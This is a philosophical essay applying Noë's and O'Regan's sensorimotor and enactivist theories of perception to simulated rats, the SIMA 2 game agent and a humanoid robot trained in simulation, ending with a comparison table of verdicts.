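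This concedes a lot to simulation. To supply the right stimulation, the scientist's equipment would have to calculate the sensory effects of each motor signal the brain sent, as a physics engine and a renderer do. If such equipment can provide a living brain with a world, a world can be computed. The concession doesn't extend to the simulated rat, however, because Noë is describing a living brain and the rat has a trained network instead.

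In the same talk, Noë complains that virtual reality has "huge shortcomings". A flight simulator is comparatively easy to build, since it needs only a good replica of a cockpit and surroundings that react. Most games and digital technology are much less convincing, he thinks, partly because our attention depends on landmarks and other things in the world. This complaint is about how much virtual worlds contained in 2008. It applies to a maze whose walls reveal nothing new up close, but a programmer could fix this by adding detail.

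Other remarks by Noë give more support to the view that simulation itself is the problem. In a 2015 reply to the philosopher Miriam Kyselo, he denies that perceivers construct the world or other people. He says our experience of them depends on their existence: "If they weren't there, we couldn't achieve access to them." A critic could add that the simulated ball isn't there and conclude that the rat has access to nothing. But Noë doesn't say that the ball isn't there, and Chalmers, who holds that virtual objects are real, would reject that claim.

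The critic might instead say that the rat only ever receives pictures. In the 2008 talk, Noë says that Hillary Clinton shows up in a newspaper photograph as "there but not there". We gain access to how she looks by exploring something that is not her. This describes a researcher watching the rat on a monitor better than it describes the rat. The researcher can look away from the monitor or walk behind it, whereas the rat never comes across its camera image as one object among others. The rat can also see the back of the box by walking round it, while walking round the newspaper would not show a viewer the back of Clinton's head.

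More recently, in *The enactive approach*, Noë (2021) put the requirement in terms of meaning. He calls presence the chief problem in the study of the mind and writes that it implies a world in which things show up "within a skein of meaningful relations", some in the foreground and others in the background. Thompson (2025), in *Enaction as the bringing forth of worlds*, points out that a world in this sense can't be the universe that physicists describe, because physics has no foreground and background.

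If Thompson is right, an agent doesn't lose its world merely because MuJoCo has replaced ordinary physics. But MuJoCo can't supply a world of this kind. It stores the coordinates of the ball and of every floor tile in the same way, and the ball can stand out only if it matters to the rat. Whether an agent has a world would then depend on whether anything matters to it.

### Something at stake

In 2008, Noë said that explaining consciousness and explaining life are "in effect the same problem". He argued that we recognise an organism by seeing it as a whole that is distinct from its surroundings. Once we do, we can ask what it needs, a question that makes no sense for the chemicals in a soup. He claimed that it at least makes sense to talk of a mind wherever there is life, though he did not conclude that bacteria have minds.

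Noë applied this to computers in a 2014 blog post for American public radio, *Artificial Intelligence, Really, Is Pseudo-Intelligence*. He thinks an amoeba is smarter than Watson, the IBM computer that beat human champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, because the amoeba seeks food, makes itself, and organises its surroundings "into a place of value". In his view, Watson answered no questions, and people used it to play the game as they use clocks to tell the time.

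In *Rage against the machine* (2024), Noë traces all concern to disturbance. He writes that human beings always have "a pebble in the shoe", and that the irritation moves them to do things differently. He quotes the philosopher Hans Jonas, who called irritability the germ of having a world. Without disturbance, Noë writes, there would be no goals, no world and no consciousness. He says computers make moves in games that people care about but "don't have concerns of their own". In his abstract for a 2025 lecture at the Stanford Humanities Center, he likewise places consciousness "in the midst of feeling, longing, striving, coping".

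None of these arguments is about simulated worlds, and all of them apply to physical machines. Watson was a roomful of hardware that played against real opponents. Sony's table tennis robot hits a real ball, but nothing happens to it if it loses. If the simulated rat fails by these arguments, it fails because it is an artefact, and giving it a metal body would not help.

Noë's texts differ on whether an artefact could ever have a mind. In *Out of our heads*, he holds that computers can't think "largely for the same reason that brains can't": meaningful thought requires a whole animal engaged with its environment. This rules out thought in an isolated computer, as in an isolated brain, but leaves open whether a computer with a body and needs could think. In the 2014 post, he also leaves the matter open, saying he will start to worry when IBM builds a machine with the agency and awareness of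 an amoeba. In the 2024 essay, however, he mocks the idea that our devices might one day open artificial eyes and "behold a shiny world of their very own", and he ends by saying that no computer can make meaning as we do.

*LLMs don't know anything*, a letter by Goddu, Noë and Thompson from the same year, shows which parts of Noë's case apply to simulated agents. They reply to a suggestion that language models might acquire knowledge of the world by predicting text. They imagine someone who sees coloured lights on a wall, always in the order green, yellow, red. That person could learn to predict the next colour without knowing that a traffic light outside produces the sequence, or what would change it. People and other animals learn about causes by acting and seeing what changes as a result.

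The simulated rat does better than a language model on this part of the letter, because it learns to collect orbs by moving and receiving rewards, and so learns from what follows its own actions. The rest of the letter applies to both. Goddu and colleagues compare models to maps and abacuses, tools that serve human purposes and have no destinations or debts of their own. They also say that people learn by making the differences they need to make "in our lives as social, biological organisms".

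The sensorimotor theory itself gives Noë a reason to care whose purposes an agent serves, because O'Regan and Noë explained mastery in terms of what a system is for. The reward determines the simulated rat's purpose, but engineers chose that reward and usually stop computing it when training ends. If the trained rat then misses a jump, the program returns it to the start of the corridor, and only the researcher who wanted it to succeed has lost anything.

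The amoeba didn't choose its purposes either, since evolution gave it its needs. This is a good answer to the view that designed purposes can't be genuine. But the consequences of failure still differ, because an amoeba that keeps missing its food dies.

### The enactivist case for life

Other philosophers have worked out the link between life and perception in more detail than Noë has. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes his sensorimotor enactivism from the version that Thompson, Ezequiel Di Paolo and others developed out of *The Embodied Mind* (1991), by Francisco Varela, Thompson and Eleanor Rosch. On their version, a living being is an autonomous agent, meaning that it continually produces and maintains itself, and its world is whatever bears on that activity.

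In *Sensorimotor subjectivity and the enactive approach to experience*, Thompson welcomes the work of O'Regan, Noë and Myin but thinks that bodiliness and grabbiness describe how sensory input behaves without explaining how there comes to be a self that has the experience. Thompson looks for that self in the organism's regulation of its own body, which shows up in states such as being hungry or full, alert or tired.

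Thompson gives the example of a teacup, which we grasp according to its position relative to our hands and with the aim of sipping from it. An agent that never gets thirsty probably couldn't see a cup as something to drink from. But the example supports a narrower conclusion than Thompson wants, because thirst may explain why the cup is inviting without explaining why it looks round. O'Regan and Noë accounted for how shapes look without mentioning needs.

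Organisms also change the places they live in, by building nests and dams or wearing trails, which biologists call niche construction. Thompson takes it to show that organisms literally make their worlds, and quotes Di Paolo's remark that a world arises "through the material consequences of meaningful engagements". Noë long resisted this way of talking. He wrote in 2021, "We make experience, not the world," but he now accepts that we alter the world by acting in it and, in that sense, make it. The simulated rat can roll a ball but can't wear a path in the floor unless a programmer has written a rule for wear. But a robot in a tiled laboratory can do little more, so this is again a difference in how much an agent can do in its world.

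Tom Froese and Tom Ziemke applied these ideas to artificial intelligence in 2009. They argued that connecting an agent's sensors to its motors in a closed loop does not give it goals of its own. To have its own goals, the agent would have to produce and maintain itself and regulate its interactions with its surroundings to stay viable. Di Paolo had earlier argued that self-maintenance is not enough for things to go better or worse for an organism. The organism must also be able to notice that it is heading for breakdown and act to prevent it.

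### Giving a simulated agent something to lose

A programmer might reply that simulated agents can have needs and can die. The programmer could give the rat an energy store and slow its legs when the store runs low, but the rat's body would still exist when the store was empty. The programmer could go further and simulate a cell that has to keep rebuilding itself.

Suppose the cell's membrane consists of 100 pieces, and five of them break off every minute. Simulated reactions inside the cell make five new pieces a minute while there is food, but only two when the food runs out. A starving cell's membrane shrinks by three pieces a minute. If the cell bursts when only 70 are left, it has ten minutes to find more food. If it can also detect the shortage and swim towards food, it regulates itself roughly as Di Paolo requires. The reactions stop when there is no membrane to contain them, so the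 cell's death is more than a label that the programmer attaches to a low score.

The enactivist can answer that nothing physical is at risk when the simulated cell starves, not even the computer's chips. The cell's membrane is a set of numbers, and a researcher who has saved an earlier state can restore the cell any number of times. An amoeba's chemistry sustains the molecules that carry it out, but the simulated cell does nothing to sustain the circuits it runs on, which depend on a power station and a maintenance crew.

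The programmer can point out that most of an amoeba's molecules also survive its death. Its organised activity ends, but when the simulated cell bursts, an organised pattern of electrical activity in the computer ends too. This refutes the claim that nothing physical is lost, but it doesn't answer the narrower objection that the simulated cell never kept its own physical parts in order.

Whether that matters depends on whether self-maintenance requires particular materials, as digestion does, or can be carried out in any material, as chess can. The storm objection is therefore stronger here than it was against perceiving, because sensorimotor laws concern only movement and input, while metabolism also involves energy and material. Thompson and Cosmelli hold that the material matters, since they count a living body among the minimal requirements for consciousness. Noë's remark that the amoeba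 "makes itself" is compatible with either view.

Ordinary robots fall short on both readings. A robot with a flat battery stops, but it doesn't fall apart, and it works again once someone charges it. The simulated cell's organisation is closer to an amoeba's than the robot's is. Being simulated would be decisive only if engineers built a machine that continually remade its own parts from materials around it. On the material reading, that machine could meet the requirement, but an exact simulation of it could not.

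### Practices and resistance

Noë's recent work also describes people as taking part in practices that they can question and change. The idea is already in the 2015 paper, where Noë argues that language is an activity in which people use rules and are not merely subject to them. When two speakers misunderstand each other, they rephrase, object to a word or argue about what it means, and all of this is part of speaking the language.

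In *The Entanglement*, Noë (2023) extends the idea to art and philosophy, which he thinks free people to some degree from habit, technology and even biology. The 2024 essay uses the example of the piano. Learners have to adapt their hands and posture to a machine they didn't design, and they never fully succeed. Noë thinks music comes out of this struggle, in which players both submit to the instrument and resist it. He says computers do not resist in this way.

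The essay also calls games, as computer scientists see them, "virtual worlds" with fixed rules and settled criteria of success. Noë is writing about chess and similar games, but the description fits the simulated rat. Each orb brings a set reward, and the rat cannot question whether orbs are worth collecting. The table tennis robot cannot question whether a point is worth winning either, though its table is real. Engineers do disturb such agents in training, for example by pushing them every few seconds, and a policy learns to keep its balance. But the pushes fall short of what Noë means by resistance, because they never call the task into question.

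One argument in the essay might seem to single out simulated agents. A computation needs inputs and outputs that someone can specify exactly. Noë thinks typed text meets this condition but live speech, with its "breathy, hot movement", does not. He accuses Alan Turing of hiding the difficulty by having the players in his imitation game type their messages. In a simulator, the body and the world are both exactly specified, down to the forces on the rat's paws, but a robot's movements are also affected by air, dust and wear that nobody has specified.

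But the robot's policy receives only numbers from its camera and joint sensors and sends only numbers to its motors. If exact inputs and outputs ruled out perception, they would rule it out for the robot too. Noë uses the argument to show that exchanging typed messages is a poor substitute for conversation, and does not apply it to seeing or touching.

Noë also probably doesn't mean that perceiving requires taking part in practices. The 2015 paper explicitly leaves animals aside. In his reply to Kyselo, Noë compares being a person to being a shortstop, a fielding position that exists only within the practice of baseball. Someone must already be a living human being to take up either role, so the practices can't be what makes them a living being. According to Thompson, the 2021 paper allows that animals have worlds, which show up for them in ways that suit their forms of life. So on Noë's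 view a world shows up for a living rat, even though the rat doesn't dispute the rules of its maze either.

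## Judging three kinds of agent by the theory

Engineers rarely test their agents for the abilities that O'Regan and Noë describe, so to judge an agent by the sensorimotor theory, we have to rely on experiments designed for other purposes, such as comparing a network with a brain or getting a robot to fetch a bowl. Researchers have published enough detail to attempt this for the simulated rats, a game-playing agent built on a language model, and a humanoid robot that learned in simulation.

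### Simulated rats that move well and sense little

The 2019 rat has a camera but, as Merel and colleagues acknowledge, no hearing, smell or whiskers. The best evidence that it has mastered any visual laws comes from an experiment on its network, which has a core that combines the camera image with the body readings, and further layers that produce the commands. During the ball-tapping task, the researchers held selected units at their average level of activity. Holding 64 units in the last layer this way disrupted the spinning jump that the rat used to reach the ball. When they did the same to units in the core, the rat still jumped but sometimes missed the ball.

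The core therefore seems to help aim the rat's movements at things around it. This suggests some mastery, but the experiment can't show which laws the core uses. Turning the camera and measuring the rat's mistakes would be a better test.

A later virtual rat moves much more naturally. In *A virtual rodent predicts the structure of neural activity across behaviours*, Aldarondo, Merel and colleagues (2024) trained networks to copy the recorded movements of real rats. Each network receives the current state of the simulated body and the movements the real rat made over the next 20 to 200 milliseconds, and it outputs torques for 38 joints. In terms of the law s′ = S(F(x, u)), it starts from the body readings that should come next and finds the command u that will produce them, which engineers call an inverse model.

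The networks could also copy movements that were not in their training data. This is good evidence that they had mastered the mechanical laws of the body, because they were not just repeating commands that had worked before. The networks' activity also predicted the activity of neurons in two movement-related regions of real rats' brains better than any feature of the rats' movements did. A software bug had excluded many usable neurons from this comparison. In *Author Correction*, Aldarondo, Merel and colleagues (2025) raised the total from 2,092 to 3,831 neurons and found that the results still held.

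Although the rat had mastered moving its body, it could not see, because the networks' inputs did not include a camera image. A recording determined where it went.

The 2026 rat can choose where to go, but it can't see either. *A latent control model for realistic rodent motion* calls it effectively "blind and deaf", since it senses only its body, touch and a stand-in for smell. One part of its controller picks movements at random from those that would be natural in its current posture. When this part controlled the rat, its behaviour was as varied as that of the real rats in the recordings, although it had no task and sensed nothing at a distance.

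People often mistake fluent movement for mastery of the laws of perception. The 2019 rat uses its camera, even though it moves awkwardly. The two later rats move gracefully but are blind, so judging the three rats' eyesight by their gait would rank them in the wrong order.

Each treat in the 2026 rat's arena gives off a simulated scent that fades with distance, and the rat receives the scent's gradient, which points in the direction where the scent gets stronger. A real animal has to work out this direction by comparing samples, for example by moving its nose. The simulator computes it for the rat, which only has to learn to walk the right way.

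The rat does learn when to search at random and when to make directed movements. A version without this switch failed when the treats were far from the starting point. On O'Regan's account, the switch does not give the rat cognitive access, though one could argue that there is a trace of it because the rat uses the fact that it smells nothing useful as a reason to explore. A thermostat also changes what it does when a reading changes. To have cognitive access, the rat would have to be able to use the same fact for other purposes, and the switch has only one use.

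### A game player that describes what it sees

*SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, 2025) describes a Google DeepMind agent that follows instructions in three-dimensional video games. The agent is a small version of the language model Gemini, trained further on gameplay. It sees the same screen as a human player and acts through 96 keys and a mouse, without access to the game's hidden data. It has no touch or sense of limb position, so its body is little more than a viewpoint it can steer and use to reach things.

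Each game's engine sets the sensorimotor laws. In one training game, for example, gravity varies between planets and asteroids. SIMA 2 can also act in worlds produced by Genie 3, a learned world simulator. Genie 3 is a separate system, so in those worlds SIMA 2 is interacting with something outside itself rather than practising on its own predictions.

Without the gameplay training, the small Gemini model succeeded at 3.2% of tasks and a larger one at 7.0%. Both can answer questions about three-dimensional scenes, so the result illustrates the difference between stating sensorimotor laws and using them. Some failures may have come from incorrectly formatted commands, although the SIMA Team worked hard on prompts to prevent this.

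With the training, SIMA 2 completed tasks in 26 of 50 categories in Minecraft, a game it had not practised. It also found its way to landmarks in new photorealistic worlds generated by Genie 3. It could not have memorised routes through them, so it must have learned something general about how a view changes with movement. This is better evidence of visual mastery than we have for any of the rats.

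Success rates in games are a poor measure of that mastery, though. Sighted people who were new to the games succeeded on their first attempts at about 19% of a sample of the Minecraft tasks and 32% of those in ASKA, a Viking survival game. Many tasks also involve menus, and opening a menu changes the screen without moving the viewpoint.

SIMA 2 also writes about what it is doing. When it had to find a campfire in ASKA, it wrote that it would start by looking around. Then something appeared in the distance, and it wrote, "That might be a campfire. I'll go check it out." This looks like cognitive access, because the agent seems to be planning around the fact that it can't yet see well enough.

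Another common mistake is to treat a language model's report as proof of access. To teach SIMA 2 to reason in words, the SIMA Team selected recordings of successful play and had a larger Gemini model add reasoning afterwards to fit the visible scene and the recorded actions. SIMA 2 therefore learned to produce plausible explanations of actions, which it could do whether or not the explanations guided what it did. If they didn't guide its actions, they would be no better evidence of access than the message on O'Regan's dishwashing robot.

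There is some reason to think SIMA 2's written reasoning guides what it does. It receives its earlier reasoning as part of its later input, and a further stage of training rewarded it for completing tasks. In one example, a user told it to go to the house "colored like a ripe tomato", and it wrote that this meant the red house before going there. A researcher could test whether the reasoning guides it by changing "red" to "blue" in that text and seeing which house it goes to.

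If SIMA 2 went to the blue house, this would show that it uses what it writes about houses. O'Regan also requires access to facts about one's own perceiving, such as that fog is hiding the end of the street. A researcher could test for this by adding fog during a search and seeing whether SIMA 2 moved closer before deciding that the house was not there.

The SIMA Team also connected SIMA 2 to a larger Gemini model, which processed recent video, gave instructions and wrote a summary for its own later use. The pair could follow a diagram for building a campfire. If the larger model does the planning, any cognitive access belongs to the pair, not to SIMA 2 alone.

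It is unknown whether sudden events can grab SIMA 2's attention. It receives new frames periodically and sends its actions in batches, so it could miss a brief flash. It is relatively weak at combat, but the SIMA Team attributes this partly to how difficult the movements are. A test for grabbiness would have to measure whether a sudden attack disrupts its reasoning about something else.

### A humanoid before and after transfer

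In *FetchMan*, Rayyan, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a policy in simulation to make a humanoid robot walk up to a bowl and pick it up. The policy receives images from cameras on the head and wrist, along with the robot's height, its tilt, the angles of its waist and right arm, and how far its gripper is open. It receives no input from touch sensors. It sends commands for walking, height, waist, arm and gripper ten times a second. A separate controller moves the legs and keeps the robot balanced.

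The policy began by copying a scripted teacher that could read the simulator's memory. Unlike the policy, the teacher had the bowl's exact position, a map of the free floor and a counter that recorded which stage of the task it had reached. The policy succeeded in 40% of simulated tests after copying 5,000 demonstrations and in 67% after 50,000, but increasing the number to 150,000 made no further difference. It often closed its gripper too soon and missed the bowl, because it lacked the counter that the teacher used to decide when to stop walking and start reaching.

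The policy has only the information it can get from its own images and body readings, and the early grasps show how much this leaves out. It is easy to credit the agent with information that is available only in the simulator. For example, someone who saw only the teacher's demonstrations might conclude that the robot always knows where the bowl is.

Rayyan and colleagues then had the policy practise each task eight times from the same starting position, with small random differences in its commands. The training program made commands from successful attempts more likely and those from failed attempts less likely. The policy learned to keep walking until the bowl was within reach, and its success rate in simulation rose to 83%. This is good evidence that it had mastered the relation between how the bowl looks and whether the arm can reach it. The figure may be slightly too high, because the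 researchers used the same 100 tests to choose the best version of the policy and to measure its success rate.

The same network, without training on real data, then controlled a physical robot in unfamiliar rooms and fetched the bowl in 22 of 30 attempts (73.3%). With so few attempts, the difference from 83% could easily be chance. Success rates can fall much further when a policy is transferred to a physical robot. In *HUMANO* (2026), the most successful policy fell from 72.5% in simulation to 45.0% on a humanoid robot.

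The policy has no memory and chooses its commands from only the latest images and body readings, so it can't use its recent movements to work out how a camera is mounted or how slippery the floor is. The simulator varied the camera's position and field of view between practice runs. The policy must therefore have learned to tolerate such differences, unless it can detect them from a single pair of images.

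Each time the policy processes new images, it produces 16 commands, and the robot carries out eight of them before the policy processes images again. If someone snatched the bowl away just after the policy had taken in an image, the robot could keep reaching for the empty spot for up to 0.8 seconds. The next images would change the commands, but they would not interrupt any other thinking, because the policy does none. The balance controller runs five times as fast and may react sooner to a push, but that reaction is more like a reflex than a shift of attention.

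### The embodiment indicator

In their 2023 report *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence*, Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues drew a list of indicators of consciousness from several scientific theories. *Agnosticism About Artificial Consciousness* (2024) reproduces the list. To meet the indicator for embodiment, a system must model how its actions affect what it senses ("output-input contingencies, including some systematic effects") and use this model in perception or control.

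The 2023 report does not require an agent to have a physical body to count as embodied. It considers the 2019 rat, a system called PaLM-E that controls physical robots, and AdA, an agent that moves through virtual worlds. It suggests AdA may be the most likely of the three to qualify. According to *From cacophony to hierarchy*, both the report and a 2025 article by Butlin and colleagues rely on assumptions such as computational functionalism. On that view, it does not matter whether an agent's input comes from a real maze or a simulated one.

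The embodiment indicator proposed by Butlin, Long and colleagues is much easier to meet than the sensorimotor theory's conditions. A model used only for control is enough, so the blind rat of 2024 appears to qualify with its inverse model. A working missile guidance system would qualify too if it used a model of how its turns shift the image, although O'Regan thinks it feels nothing. Butlin, Long and colleagues do not treat embodiment as sufficient for consciousness, since it is only one item on their list.

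The indicator is stricter in one respect because it requires a model, whereas O'Regan and Degenaar think an agent can have mastery without storing a forecast for every movement. The humanoid might know when a bowl is within reach without containing anything we could identify as a model of reaching.

*From cacophony to hierarchy* proposes indicators that are closer to the sensorimotor theory. It distinguishes being subject to sensorimotor laws from mastering them, and says that an agent with mastery should be surprised when the laws fail. A separate indicator is being constrained by an environment. The paper warns that a simulation "may not suffice" for this, because programmed limits lack "the same direct causal force" as physical ones. This would separate the humanoid's simulated practice from its real attempts. But a simulated wall still stops the rat from seeing what is behind it, and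 the humanoid's policy coped with both programmed and physical limits.

### The verdicts

In the table, the 2001 conditions are those that O'Regan and Noë set for seeing, without the further ones they set for conscious experience.

| | Simulated rat, 2019 | Simulated rat, 2026 | SIMA 2 | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senses | Camera, body readings, paw touch | Body readings, touch, scent gradient | Screen image and text | Two cameras, body readings |
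| Actions | 38 independent movements | Joint torques | Keys and mouse | Walking, height, waist, arm and gripper commands |
| Source of the laws | Physics engine and renderer | Physics engine and a formula for scent | Game engines or Genie 3 | Physics engine and renderer, then the real world |
| Evidence of mastery | Some for vision | Good for moving its body, limited for scent | Good for finding its way by sight | Good for approaching and grasping |
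| Can sudden events seize its processing? | Probably not | Probably not | Unknown | No |
| Does it use its own perceiving in planning? | No sign of it | No sign of it | Unknown | No |
| Embodiment indicator | Unknown | Probably met, through control | Unknown | Unknown |
| 2001 conditions | Probably met for a few visual laws | Not met for sight, doubtful for scent | Probably met | Probably met before and after transfer |
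| O'Regan's later conditions | Not met | Not met | Unknown | Not met |
| Noë: bodily skill | Met | Met | Partly met | Met |
| Noë: access to a world beyond the glance | Unknown | Not met | Partly met | Not met for things out of view |
| Noë: something at stake | Not met | Not met | Not met | Not met |

SIMA 2 only partly meets Noë's requirement of bodily skill because it has so little body. Its training falls somewhere between the experiences of the two kittens on Held and Hein's carousel, one of which walked while the other was carried. Like the carried kitten, SIMA 2 mostly saw the results of someone else's movements, because most of its data came from recordings of people playing. But it also received the commands that produced each view, and it later practised for itself.

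SIMA 2 comes closest to having access to things outside its current view, because it can search for a campfire that isn't on the screen. Its short memory limits how long it can keep track of things it has passed. The 2019 rat's network also has a memory, so it might keep track of a hidden ball, but that would need testing. The humanoid can't keep track of a hidden bowl in either setting, because once the bowl has left both images and the robot has finished its current commands, nothing in the policy depends on where the bowl was.

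Transfer from simulation to the real world therefore changes the source of the humanoid's sensorimotor laws, but it does not change any of the theory's verdicts unless one insists that movement must happen in physical space. A real kitchen contains far more detail than a simulated one, but the policy still has access only to what its cameras show at that moment.

The real robot has nothing to lose in a fall, even though it can break an arm. Its owners would bear the loss, just as the researcher does when the simulated rat misses a jump.
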